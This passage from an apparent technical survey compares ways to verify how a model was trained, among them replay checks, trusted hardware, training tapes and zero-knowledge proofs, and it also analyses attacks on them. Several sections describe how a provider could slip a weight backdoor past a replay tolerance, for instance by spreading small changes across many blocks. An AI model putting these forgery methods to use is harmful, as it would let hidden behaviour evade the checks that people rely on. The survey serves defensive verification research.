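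The test works against a determined forger only if the order of the data is seeded. A forger who could choose the order could invent checkpoints, compute every example's loss at each one, and assign each example to the interval where its loss happened to fall the most. Deriving the order from the data removes that choice.

Choi and colleagues also measure replay error relative to the movement of the weights, dividing it by the average length of the logged and replayed updates. If the replay doesn't move the weights, the ratio is 2, the highest possible value, so any limit below 2 rejects a learning rate of zero. This measure is close to Fang and colleagues' proportional tolerance. If the limit were loose, a forger could exploit it in the same way, by turning genuine updates towards the stolen weights.

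### The spoofs they tried and the attacks left open

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of spoof on GPT-2.

| Spoof | What the forged log did | Memorisation tests | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Switched to a different training run after the ninth checkpoint | Memory of earlier data stopped abruptly | The tests, and a jump in the weights |
| Interpolation | Trained for five checkpoints, then drew a straight line to the final weights | The expected pattern was missing | The tests alone |
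| Data addition | Left out extra data used in one interval (50% more of the same kind, or 5% of computer code) | No difference | A larger weight change, then replay |
| Data subtraction | Claimed data that the prover had skipped (5%, 50% or 95%) | The estimated limit on skipped data rose | The tests, with replay to confirm |

In the interpolation spoof, the forger could choose points that made the held-out loss look normal, but the memorisation tests still exposed the spoof. The subtraction estimate was close to zero for honest intervals of GPT-2 and of models with 410 million and one billion weights, but it was too loose to be useful for a model with 70 million. As the learning rate fell near the end of training, memorisation also became harder to see in the smallest model but remained clear in the largest.

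Choi and colleagues say that their methods address all published attacks on proof-of-learning that can be scaled up. They did not run the attacks that use altered images or rearranged starting weights, so for those the claim rests on the argument about seeds. Their experiments cover language models trained for about one or two passes over their data. They expect that the tests may need changes for models trained for many passes, such as ResNet-20, which is trained on each image 200 times. The results are early, and Choi and colleagues describe them as an opening proposal.

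The protocol's most serious weakness is that it can miss added data. The verifier cannot test whether a model has memorised examples the verifier has never seen, and a modest addition in a few intervals may cause no visible jump in the weights. The protocol therefore cannot yet detect a small amount of copyrighted text or data that plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a special input. A small direct change to the weights could also go undetected. A prover could hide a larger addition by skipping an equal amount of the declared data, or by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while, so that the weights move as far as expected. Replaying the right interval should reveal this, but the verifier would not see the jump it normally uses to choose that interval. Choi and colleagues did not test whether combined attacks could defeat their checks.

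To make the seed, the prover must know the dataset before training starts. A prover who receives data in large portions can make a new seed for each one, but the method does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training. The verifier also needs hardware that can replay parts of the run and, in the protocol as tested, access to the prover's data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the verifier only hashes at first and running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

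## Narrowing the tolerance

An interpolated log passes because its consecutive checkpoints are less than δ apart. If δ were zero, they would have to be identical, and every checkpoint would equal the random starting weights. Researchers have therefore tried to shrink the tolerance in later schemes. Some schemes make the replay exact, and others compare smaller pieces of the computation, on which honest parties differ less.

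### Why two honest replays differ

The processor rounds every result to the roughly seven digits of a 32-bit number, so the order of operations affects the outcome. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the nearest 32-bit numbers are eight apart at that size. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the processor subtracts first and then adds 1, the answer is 1.

Training consists largely of long sums, which a graphics processor splits among many threads. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways the order of addition can change. Manufacturers' libraries reorder sums and merge operations, each processor model does this differently, and the threads don't always finish in the same order. Two runs on the same machine can therefore give different results, and fixing the software settings doesn't fully prevent this.

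### Exact replay

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava and colleagues removed the disagreement between processors. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which keeps about seven. Two processors usually disagree only in the last few of the 16 digits, so both get the same number after rounding.

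The exception is a result almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers, which one processor may round up and the other down. If the two processors' 64-bit results differ by one part in 10¹⁵ and neighbouring 32-bit numbers are one part in 10⁷ apart, the halfway point falls between the two results about once in 100 million values. A training step that produces a billion intermediate values would have about ten such cases, and one is enough to make all the later weights differ.

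The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a result falls close to a halfway point. Someone repeating the training computes the same step in 64-bit arithmetic and follows the logged direction for those results. An adaptive threshold sets how close a result must be to the halfway point to be logged. If the trainer logged every decision at two bits each, a step with a billion values would add 250 megabytes, and 78,000 such steps would add about 20 terabytes. But if the threshold is too narrow, the log misses a case and an honest trainer appears to have cheated.

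Srivastava and colleagues used this method to replicate the training of ResNet-50 and GPT-2 exactly. Besides the log, the method needs extra memory and time, because 64-bit values take twice the space of 32-bit ones and consumer graphics processors compute them far more slowly.

Exact agreement makes it possible to find a mismatch with few comparisons. The trainer and an auditor who repeats the run each hash their checkpoints and build a Merkle tree, combining the hashes in pairs until one hash covers the whole run. If the top hashes match, the runs are identical. If they differ, the two parties compare the hashes for each half of the run, then split the earlier half that differs and compare again, until they reach the first step on which they disagree. This takes about 17 rounds for 78,000 steps. A referee then re-runs only the disputed step to see who is right.

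The scheme is called optimistic because the client accepts the result unless an auditor objects. It still assumes that at least one honest auditor has the data and is willing to repeat the entire training run, which is far more work than replaying a few intervals.

The replication results show that honest parties agree, but they don't cover a trainer who falsifies the rounding log. A rough calculation suggests that a forger would gain little by doing so. A false entry can move a value by at most one 32-bit step, or about one part in ten million. ResNet-20's weight vector has a length of about 55, so even if a forger pushed every weight in the right direction at an otherwise idle training step, the vector would move by less than 0.00001. Reaching a stolen model 71.4 away would take more than ten million such steps. An auditor can limit this movement further by following the log only where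 the auditor's own result is close to a halfway point.

### What exact replay leaves to the prover

Exact replay prevents interpolation spoofs. It also stops forgers from steering genuine updates towards a target, which a proportional tolerance allows. To hide training data, a forger would need a substitute batch that produces exactly the same update, and nobody knows an efficient way to build one from valid pixels.

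But exact replay only checks that the declared computation gives the declared result. The prover still declares the data, the learning rate and the starting point.

- Training on poisoned or altered images replays as exactly as training on clean ones.
- Steps with a learning rate near zero reproduce perfectly, so a prover can pad a short run to any length.
- If the log begins with a network that the prover trained elsewhere on undeclared data, the replay starts after the part that the prover wants to hide.

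A training program whose loss pulls the weights towards a stolen model also passes exact replay, because the program really produces every checkpoint. This check therefore reduces the problem of spoofing to stochastic spoofs, for which precedence is still an unproven assumption.

A client who orders the training can set all three in advance. In a dispute over a stolen model, the verifier must rely on other rules, such as the test of the starting weights, a list of accepted algorithms or a seed derived from the data.

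### Comparing blocks of layers and steps

Rounding errors build up over every layer and step, so when exact replay is impractical, a verifier can limit the error by shortening the replay. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. Its system, AFTUNE, divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few steps.

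The provider stores each block's inputs and outputs and sends the client hashes of them. These records include the activations (the values one layer passes to the next), the gradients passed back, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of the block. The client later picks blocks at random. A trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect or tamper with, re-runs each chosen block and compares the results with the stored ones. The client learns only whether they match.

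The tolerance applies to the relative error, which for an activation y and its replayed value ŷ is

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

Each block starts where the previous one ended, so the hashes form a chain back to the client's data and the base model. The provider must publish the base model's hash before it has a contract. The checks therefore cover the data, the settings and the starting weights, which are fixed by the client or the public record.

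On Llama-3.1-8B, with blocks of four layers and eight steps, recording added 21% to the training time and used 146 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. One pass over 100,000 examples would use about seven terabytes. Re-running one block in the trusted environment took 48 seconds. Training on 2,048 examples takes 128 steps, which makes 128 blocks across the model's 32 layers. Checking all of them would take 1.7 hours of processor time to verify 63 seconds of training. The blocks can run in parallel, but in practice a client would check only a sample, which has the same limits as any random check.

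### Attacks on AFTUNE's own tolerance

Jin and colleagues tested whether a provider could do harm while staying inside the tolerance, treating activations and weights separately. For activations, they searched for the smallest change that makes the model give a different answer, or one particular wrong answer. The attacker could alter the activations at every block boundary, since many small changes are harder to notice than one large one.

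When the model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the changes needed were often as small as the honest errors. In those cases, any tolerance loose enough for honest providers would also admit the attack. With 32-bit numbers, honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest successful change. With 64-bit numbers they were negligible, but the check doesn't need that much separation. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32 bits as the minimum for checking activations. They add that a provider answering live requests would rarely have time to compute such an attack, but they don't count this as a security guarantee.

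They looked for the smallest change to the weights that plants a backdoor or makes the model misclassify a chosen example. To keep the required change as small as possible, they let the attacker change all the weights at once and target a single example. The change was still orders of magnitude larger than the honest replay error, even in bfloat16, so they conclude that the tolerance rules out this attack.

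That conclusion is based on comparing the whole change with the tolerance of a single block, but a provider could spread the change over many blocks. If the backdoor requires a change 1,000 times as large as τ allows, the provider can add a thousandth of it to the weights at the end of each block. Every replay starts from the already altered weights, so no single check would measure a change larger than τ. The backdoor would be complete after 1,000 blocks of eight steps, or 8,000 steps. The training in between might undo some of it, and the experiments ran for only 16 such blocks in a row, too few for this attack. This is the infinitesimal update attack with a different goal, and Jin and colleagues did not test it. Measuring the error against the length of the block's update instead of the length of the weights would make the attack harder, for the same reason that it stops interpolated checkpoints.

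AFTUNE also depends on the trusted execution environment, and the paper does not cover attacks on that hardware. The evidence that AFTUNE's tolerance is safe comes from Jin and colleagues' own tests. Besides attacks they designed, they tried BadEdit and Concept-ROT, two published methods that plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights. Both produced errors far above those of honest replays, but Jin and colleagues kept the methods' original settings and did not adapt them to stay within the tolerance.

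### Limits for single operations

The smallest piece a verifier can usefully compare is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. *TAO* compares individual operations for inference, where a provider runs a finished model and a user wants to know whether the answer is genuine. Yao and colleagues give each operation two limits on its error.

The first comes from the rules of computer arithmetic. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, each with a relative error of at most u, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. If every error pushes the same way, the computed sum ŝ differs from the true sum s by at most

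|ŝ − s| ≤ γ Σ|xᵢ|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

In practice the errors partly cancel, so a probabilistic version of the bound can replace γ with about 4u√n and hold with more than 99.9% confidence. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, this reduces the factor from the worst-case 0.00024 to 0.000015, which is 16 times tighter.

The second limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on several types of graphics processor and recorded how much the results of each operation differed. They took the largest difference at each of a range of percentiles and tripled it as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

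They then gave an attacker full knowledge of the limits. The attacker could add a small error to the result of every operation and tuned these errors together to change the model's answer. The table shows how often that succeeded. The ranges cover targets from the model's second most likely answers to answers it gave very low probability.

| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
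|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 15–59% | 0% | 6–13% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured limits, loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A limit that is mathematically guaranteed to accept honest providers can therefore be much too loose to stop a dishonest one. Under the measured limits, the failed attacks closed at most 12% of the gap between the original answer and the target. None of the 1,250 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be about 0.2%. No honest run exceeded the limits in a test with 1,000 inputs.

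The limits were measured, not proven, so a processor type outside the calibration could exceed them. In *TAO*, a provably correct check of the theoretical bound settles the clear cases, but a small committee votes on whether the rest fall within the measured limits, and a majority of its members must be honest. As with AFTUNE, *TAO*'s designers ran the attacks themselves.

Inference is also the easier case, because a deviation in one answer does not affect later answers. In training, every deviation changes the weights that the next step starts from.

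### A record made while the model trains

Replays differ from the original training mainly because the verifier uses another machine at another time. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids this by replaying a step on the trainer's own hardware moments after it first ran. The method is designed to let researchers prove which data went into a model without asking a reviewer to repeat the training.

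A program that runs beside the training writes a record, which they call a tape. For each update it contains

1. short fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer state before the update,
2. hashes of the batch,
3. the same fingerprints after the update,
4. a random number, computed from a hash of everything recorded so far, that decides whether to replay the step,
5. the outcome of the replay, if there was one.

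The program signs each entry and links it to the previous one, then discards the signing key, so nobody can rewrite an earlier entry. In the experiments, the program replayed 1% of the steps. Anyone can check the finished tape on an ordinary processor without using the training data or repeating any training.

The fingerprint of the weights, called a sketch, has to be quick enough to compute at every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns, and hashes the result. If a matrix has rows of 1,000 weights and Q has 100 columns, each row shrinks to 100 numbers. Many different rows give the same 100 numbers, so a cheat could try to change the weights without changing the sketch. Liu and Sharma prove that, for a randomly drawn Q with l columns, such a change must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it affects. The replay therefore also compares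 one randomly chosen weight, since a change to many weights is more likely to include it.

This guarantee is weak in the worst case. With 100 columns, a cheat who confines the change to a single row has to alter only 101 weights. In a model with 100 million weights, a random comparison has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting one of them, and only 1% of the steps are compared. The theorem therefore guarantees only about a one-in-100-million chance of detecting each false step, so even 100,000 false steps could go unnoticed with a probability of 99.9%. A change spread over every row would be easier to detect, since at least a tenth of all the weights would differ, but the theorem has to cover a cheat who knows to change only one row.

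A verifier can detect false data by replaying a random sample of training steps. If the trainer uses undeclared data in 300 steps, replaying 1% of all steps catches it 95% of the time. If only ten steps use undeclared data, the chance falls to 10%. In the experiments, the tape exposed nearly all cases of added, removed or swapped data at the amounts that other researchers have found sufficient for poisoning. Those experiments spread the false data evenly over the run, but if a trainer packed it into a few batches, fewer of the affected steps would be checked. The system catches added data, which the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues often miss.

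### Trying to change a model behind the sketch

Because the matrix Q is public, Liu and Sharma also tested an attacker who optimises against it. They looked for a change to a network of 100 million weights that would alter its predictions on one set of short texts while keeping the sketch and the predictions on the training texts the same. In one version, they removed the part of each update that would change the sketch. In another, they ignored the sketch and tried only to change the network's behaviour.

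The sketch detected every altered model in both versions at a tolerance of one part in 100,000. Keeping the sketch error small also prevented the attacker from changing the predictions on the chosen texts much without damaging those on the training texts. In a separate test, structured random changes small enough to escape detection left the model's most likely next words unchanged.

In exact arithmetic, an update with the visible part removed would leave the sketch unchanged, so the first result is presumably due to rounding, which puts back a little of the visible part. A verifier who computes the sketch of an honest model on different hardware also introduces rounding errors, and Liu and Sharma report no test of how often an honest model would fail at the same tolerance. This matters more because the protocol, as they describe it, hashes the sketch, and any difference in the input changes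 a hash completely. If the trainer releases the model, the tape can also contain a hash of the complete file, which would reveal any later change to it.

The attack also started from an honestly trained model and changed it once. Nobody has reported trying an attack in which the trainer adds a small hidden change to one row at a time during training. Such an attack would rely on the gap in the theorem, and such confined changes might have little effect.

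On a model with two billion weights split across two processors, the system lengthened training by up to 19% and used up to 11% more memory. This overhead is small compared with saving a full copy of the weights at every step, which would take eight gigabytes each time. The tape grows with the size of the model, but a verifier can check it as it arrives without storing it.

The overhead is low because the trainer's own machine does the replays, but this requires the scheme's largest assumption, that the program writing the tape can resist tampering by a trainer who controls the computer it runs on. The formal proof assumes a secure way of attesting that the program ran correctly, while the working version relies on obfuscation, which is meant to make the program too hard to take apart. Liu and Sharma say that the working version has had no full professional security audit. They did give the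 software to an AI agent and tell it to produce a false but valid tape, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence, since a determined attacker could spend months.

The scheme does not establish where the starting weights came from either. The verifier receives them, but if they come from an earlier training run, the tape does not show what data went into that run. The scheme does measure and limit the size of the training program, so that nobody can hide a dataset inside it. A strict enough limit might also exclude a program that contains a stolen model's weights in order to steer training towards them, although Liu and Sharma don't discuss this use.

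### Gradient statistics and replayed segments

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines a replay with a test of whether a run looks like honest training. It is meant for science, where one researcher trains a model and another has to confirm it. Before training, the researcher posts the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure to a shared ledger, which fixes the data and learning rate. The verifier then trains a reference model under the same plan.

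The first check compares statistics that both parties record at every step, such as the size of the gradient and how evenly its entries divide between positive and negative. One of them is the effective signal,

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

where ḡ is the mean of all the gradient's entries and σ² their variance. If a saboteur flips the sign of a random share s of the entries, the mean shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s while the sizes stay the same, so η falls by a factor of (1 − 2s)². Flipping 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, and flipping 30% leaves 16%. The check rejects a run below 40% of the verifier's own level, so it catches the second case and mostly misses the first.

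The second check replays ten random segments of 50 steps each. It divides the reproduction error by the distance the replayed segment moved, much as the proportional tolerance does. The verifier sets the limit at ten times the largest error found when replaying segments of the reference run.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, in 2,700 runs and tested three kinds of cheating: flipped gradient signs, corrupted labels, and partial fabrication, in which the researcher stopped training early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of earlier statistics. The replay caught every run of the first two kinds because the tampering affected every segment. No statistical detector could tell the fabricated runs from honest ones, so only the replay could expose them. It caught them about as often as expected from checking segments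 at random.

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

One of the fabricated runs passed although the verifier had drawn a segment that was partly false. The researcher had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so its error was 0.58, below the network's limit of 0.65. For the image classifier, whose operations don't reproduce exactly, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's reference run. At 0.84, a researcher could do all the training honestly and still shift the end of every segment, in any direction, by 84% of the distance the model had moved in that segment. This would save no computation, but it could lead to a model that the posted plan would never have produced. Even with limits this loose, the full check rejected 4.4% of the honest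 classifiers.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. For the attacks tested, the replay alone was as accurate as the two checks together, so most of the verification time did little to improve accuracy.

The protocol still assumes that the verifier is honest and that the choice of segments stays secret until the researcher has committed the whole run. If the verifier reveals the chosen segments one epoch at a time, a researcher who has seen all ten can safely fabricate the rest of the run. As described, the protocol also doesn't require the segments to join up or to end at the submitted model, so a researcher could log one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing the hashes at the ends of neighbouring segments would fix this.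 They also say they tested only one way of fabricating a run, and didn't test against a forger who builds a log to survive replay.

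## Replacing replay with a cryptographic proof

Even with a narrow tolerance, the verifier still has to repeat some of the training and judge whether the results are close enough. With a cryptographic proof of training, the prover does extra computation to produce a short file that the verifier can check without repeating any training. Zhang and colleagues suggested this as one defense against their own attacks.

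### What the proof shows

The statement to be proved is an equation:

W_T = Train(W_0, D)

Train is a program that fixes every detail of training, including the loss, the learning rates, the order of the batches and the rounding. The verifier holds commitments to the starting weights W_0, the dataset D and the final weights W_T, and the prover must show that running Train on W_0 and D produces W_T. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves statements of this kind and reveals nothing else about the model or the data. By comparison, a PoL verifier at k = 100 eventually sees practically every training image.

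Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime. The prover therefore stores each weight in fixed-point form, as a whole number of small units. With a unit of 1/65,536, the weight 0.1 becomes 6,554. After each multiplication, the program divides by 65,536 and rounds by a stated rule. Every machine gets the same whole numbers, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for differences between machines.

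The proof covers this fixed-point program, but graphics processors normally run floating-point calculations, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. An owner who trained in floating point can't prove that run afterwards by repeating it in fixed point, because the repeat would drift from the original weights, as ordinary replays do. The owner could instead prove that each logged checkpoint lies within δ of the fixed-point result, but that would bring back the tolerance that lets an interpolated log pass.

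### How one random number exposes a false sum

Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each entry of a product is a long sum. Most proof systems for large models check these sums with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the prover claims that the values of a polynomial f(x₁, …, xₙ) add up to S over all 2ⁿ ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g(x) in one variable, which should equal the sum with x₁ left open as x.
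2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = S, picks a random number r and sends it.
3. The value g(r) becomes the new claimed sum, with half as many terms, and the two parties repeat the procedure for the next variable.

After n rounds only one value of f remains, and the prover opens it from the commitments.

If S is false, the prover has to send a false g, because the true one would fail the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with a prime p, the random r leaves the prover with another false claim except with probability at most d/p. If the claim is still false in the last round, it contradicts the opened value. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, so with d = 2 and a prime of about 2²⁵⁵, a cheater escapes with probability at most 60/2²⁵⁵, or about 10⁻⁷⁵. By comparison, replaying 200 random intervals out of 7,800 misses a single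 false one 97% of the time.

### Soundness

The guarantee is called soundness. For every false statement x and every cheating prover with feasible computing power,

Pr[the verifier accepts a proof of x] ≤ negl(λ)

where λ is a security parameter that sets the size of the numbers involved, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant c. (The formal definition in *zkLoRA* by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) has 1 − negl(λ) on the right, which would let a cheater succeed almost every time. Their summary in words is correct.)

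A soundness theorem covers every cheating prover, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet. It shows that anyone who could cheat could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be infeasible, such as computing discrete logarithms on certain curves. Jia and colleagues had only a list of failed spoofing attempts and a conjecture about inverting gradient descent. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, accordingly class checkpoint replay as a statistical guarantee rather than a cryptographic one.

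The theorem in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also puts the proof's security at about 127 bits, so a cheater would need on the order of 2¹²⁷ operations. This figure combines the ways the proof could fail, including false sums, false table look-ups and a broken commitment.

### What proving takes

Zhang and colleagues estimated the computation needed to produce a proof in terms of n, the number of elementary operations, or gates, in the training program. Most of the general proof systems they had in mind needed on the order of n log n operations. ResNet-20 takes roughly 41 million multiplications to classify one image, so for the 78,000-step run n is about 10¹⁵ and log n is about 50, an overhead they called overwhelming.

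They also argued that a forger would have to do almost as much computation as the owner, since producing any valid proof takes O(n log n) operations. That holds only if the forger has to prove a run of the same length, because a shorter run has a smaller n and so takes less computation to prove.

Most of the computation now goes into the steps around the matrix products, and the logarithm is no longer the main problem. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, but a sumcheck of the result only works through tables of about a million entries. The prover also has to commit to the intermediate values, prove each non-linear function with table look-ups, and do much of this with 256-bit numbers. For one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory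 in total. The prover fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because it handles one layer at a time.

Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer. Liang and colleagues list 600 seconds of proving for a model with about 1,000 weights, after 3,690 seconds for the commitment. Kaizen can prove the training of VGG-11, an image classifier with ten million weights, and takes 15 minutes per training step with batches of 16 images. One pass through CIFAR-10 at that batch size takes 3,125 steps, or about 33 days of proving. Kaizen folds the proof of each step into the next, so the final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training run was.

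Some provers for simpler networks are much faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL proves a step in under a second for an eight-layer network with ten million weights. It also gives 16.7 seconds for VeriML on a small digit classifier, 11 times as long as running the computation. These figures come from different networks and hardware, and the systems do not all prove the same thing.

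Proving the training of language models became feasible with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. Liao and colleagues proved the forward pass, backward pass and update of a LoRA step for models of up to 13 billion weights. Each proof took 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran this prover on a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens of text, proving a step took 327 seconds, so a thousand such steps would take almost four days.

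*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step, the lowest figures for a language model. The paper does not report the model's size, so the claim is hard to compare with the others. Using fixed-point arithmetic and simplified functions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2–3%.

| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time |
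|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, 1,000 weights | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 30 s |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step | 0.13 s for the whole run |
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | LoRA on up to 13 billion weights | 122–249 s per step | 14–31% of proving time |
| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | LoRA, size not reported | 16.8–31.2 s per step | Under 0.2 s for the whole run |

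A PoL log requires almost no computation beyond the training, only storage for the checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues' honest CIFAR-10 run took 77 minutes, and proving it would take 53 days if proving took a thousand times as long as training, as it does for LoRA. Verification is faster with a cryptographic proof, since a Kaizen verifier needs a fraction of a second and a PoL verifier at Q = 1 repeats about 20 minutes of the run.

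Liao and colleagues' system doesn't have this advantage. If checking takes at least 14% of the proving time and proving takes a thousand times as long as training, the verifier spends more than a hundred times as long checking the proof as it would repeating the training step. The proof is then worthwhile only if the verifier isn't allowed to see the data or the weights.

### Proofs that avoid the training path

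Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by proving the finished model's test loss instead of its training. The trainer commits to the final weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the committed model's loss on them. The proving time does not depend on how long the training lasted. They estimate it at 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model by adding up benchmarks of separate operations.

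This is useful against a developer who exaggerates a model's abilities. It doesn't help in an ownership dispute, because a thief can commit to the stolen weights and prove the same loss as the owner.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the training path but proving only random parts of it. They start from an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a large training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training, so a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion to prove. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and the training specification. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, and independent devices record the traffic between machines. When an auditor picks a step, the trainer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen entries of the results are correct, in the processor's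 own floating-point arithmetic.

They estimate an overhead of 2–10% for the trainer, mostly from forcing the processors to give reproducible results. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a proof of concept to take about three years. Checking only a sample of steps also limits the system's guarantee. If a trainer falsified 1,000 steps out of a million, 200 random challenges would miss all of them 82% of the time, even if the proof of each challenged step were sound. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on repeating computations on isolated machines and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice in case they mature.

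### The earlier attacks against a full proof

If a prover supplies a sound proof of every step, most of the forgeries against PoL fail. A false record can still pass if the statement being proved leaves something unspecified.

| Attempt | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated checkpoints with a near-zero learning rate | Fails | The program doesn't end at the stolen weights |
| False steps hidden from top-Q or random checks | Fails | The proof covers every step |
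| Updates turned towards the stolen weights | Fails | There is no tolerance to exploit |
| Images altered to keep the weights still | Fails | The weights must land exactly on the next checkpoint |
| Genuine training on poisoned or altered data | Passes | Whether someone fixed and inspected the data beforehand |
| Stolen model declared as the starting point | Passes | Whether the statement restricts W_0 |
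| Loss that pulls the weights towards a stolen model | Passes | Whether the statement restricts the algorithm |
| Someone else's proof, copied | Passes | Whether the statement names the prover |
| Cheap log of valid steps | Passes, if one exists | Nothing in the proof |

The infinitesimal update attack fails. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and units of 1/65,536, a typical update to a ResNet-20 weight is about a thousandth of a unit and rounds to zero. The program therefore ends with the same weights it started with, and no proof exists that it ended with different ones.

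The data are harder to secure. Zhang and colleagues' Attacks II and III fail without any inspection of the data, because training on their images only keeps the weights near the next checkpoint. But steps on poisoned images are real training steps, as is a step on images that someone manages to fit exactly to a chosen update, so a proof would accept them. Somebody still has to examine the data, even if the prover commits to them before training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that allows this without disclosing the data. The provider commits to the data and the weights and proves that the training connects them. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the committed data, with a proof that it is correct. They will find only the kinds of tampering that their functions test for.

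The starting point matters most for fine-tuning, where every proof begins with an existing model. A thief with a stolen 13-billion-weight model could declare it as the base, train an adapter for a single step and have a valid proof in about five minutes. Akgül and colleagues prevent this by requiring a public starting model. For training from scratch, the statement can include the random generator that produced W_0 and require its seed to come from the data. Publishing a hash of W_0 is not enough, since the thief can hash the stolen weights too.

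A secret training specification creates a similar gap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the specification private to protect trade secrets, so the auditor would need a separate proof that the hidden loss function is ordinary.

A sound proof system cannot establish who trained a model first. If a thief found a sequence of genuine steps from a permitted start to the stolen weights, the statement being proved would be true, so the system would have to accept it. The computation needed for proving would offer some protection for a while. Suppose training takes one unit of computation and proving it takes 1,000. A thief who got a full-length valid log without any computation would still have to use 1,000 units to prove it, compared with the owner's 1,001. If the valid log were a hundredth as long, the thief would need only 10. Requiring a minimum length would rule out the shorter log, but the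 protection would weaken as proving became more efficient. The owner would still need an earlier date to settle who came first.

### Challenges computed from a hash

The sumcheck protocol needs a verifier who sends random numbers while the prover is working. In an ownership dispute, the owner makes the proof before a court is involved, so the court can't send them. Provers solve this with the Fiat–Shamir transform, proposed in 1986. In each round, the prover hashes everything sent so far and uses the result as the verifier's random number. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the whole exchange.

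A forger can pick PoL's random checks by rehashing, but this is infeasible against a sumcheck, where each attempt succeeds with a probability of around 10⁻⁷⁵.

In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the transform secure in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a source of perfect randomness. Real hash functions, however, are short, public programs. Researchers had known since the early 2000s how to design protocols that fail under the transform, but these examples were artificial and programmers largely ignored them.

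In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov wrote a program to break a proof system that a company was selling. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* describes the attack. The system belongs to the GKR family, which uses sumchecks to show that a program gives a certain output on a secret input. The prover hashes the program, then derives the challenges from further hashes.

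1. It receives its own hash as part of the secret input.
2. It uses this to compute the challenges that the protocol will issue.
3. It arranges its intermediate values so that the challenged places pass.

The verifier then accepts an output that the program never produced. The method works with any hash function, because the attacker can copy the function's code into the program. The researchers also showed how to hide this code inside an ordinary program without changing what that program computes.

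The attack showed that a protocol proven secure in the random oracle model is not necessarily secure with a real hash function. It did not break the interactive protocol, where the program can't know the verifier's random numbers in advance. It also did not produce false proofs about an arbitrary program that someone else had written, because the false proof needs a program with the malicious part inside.

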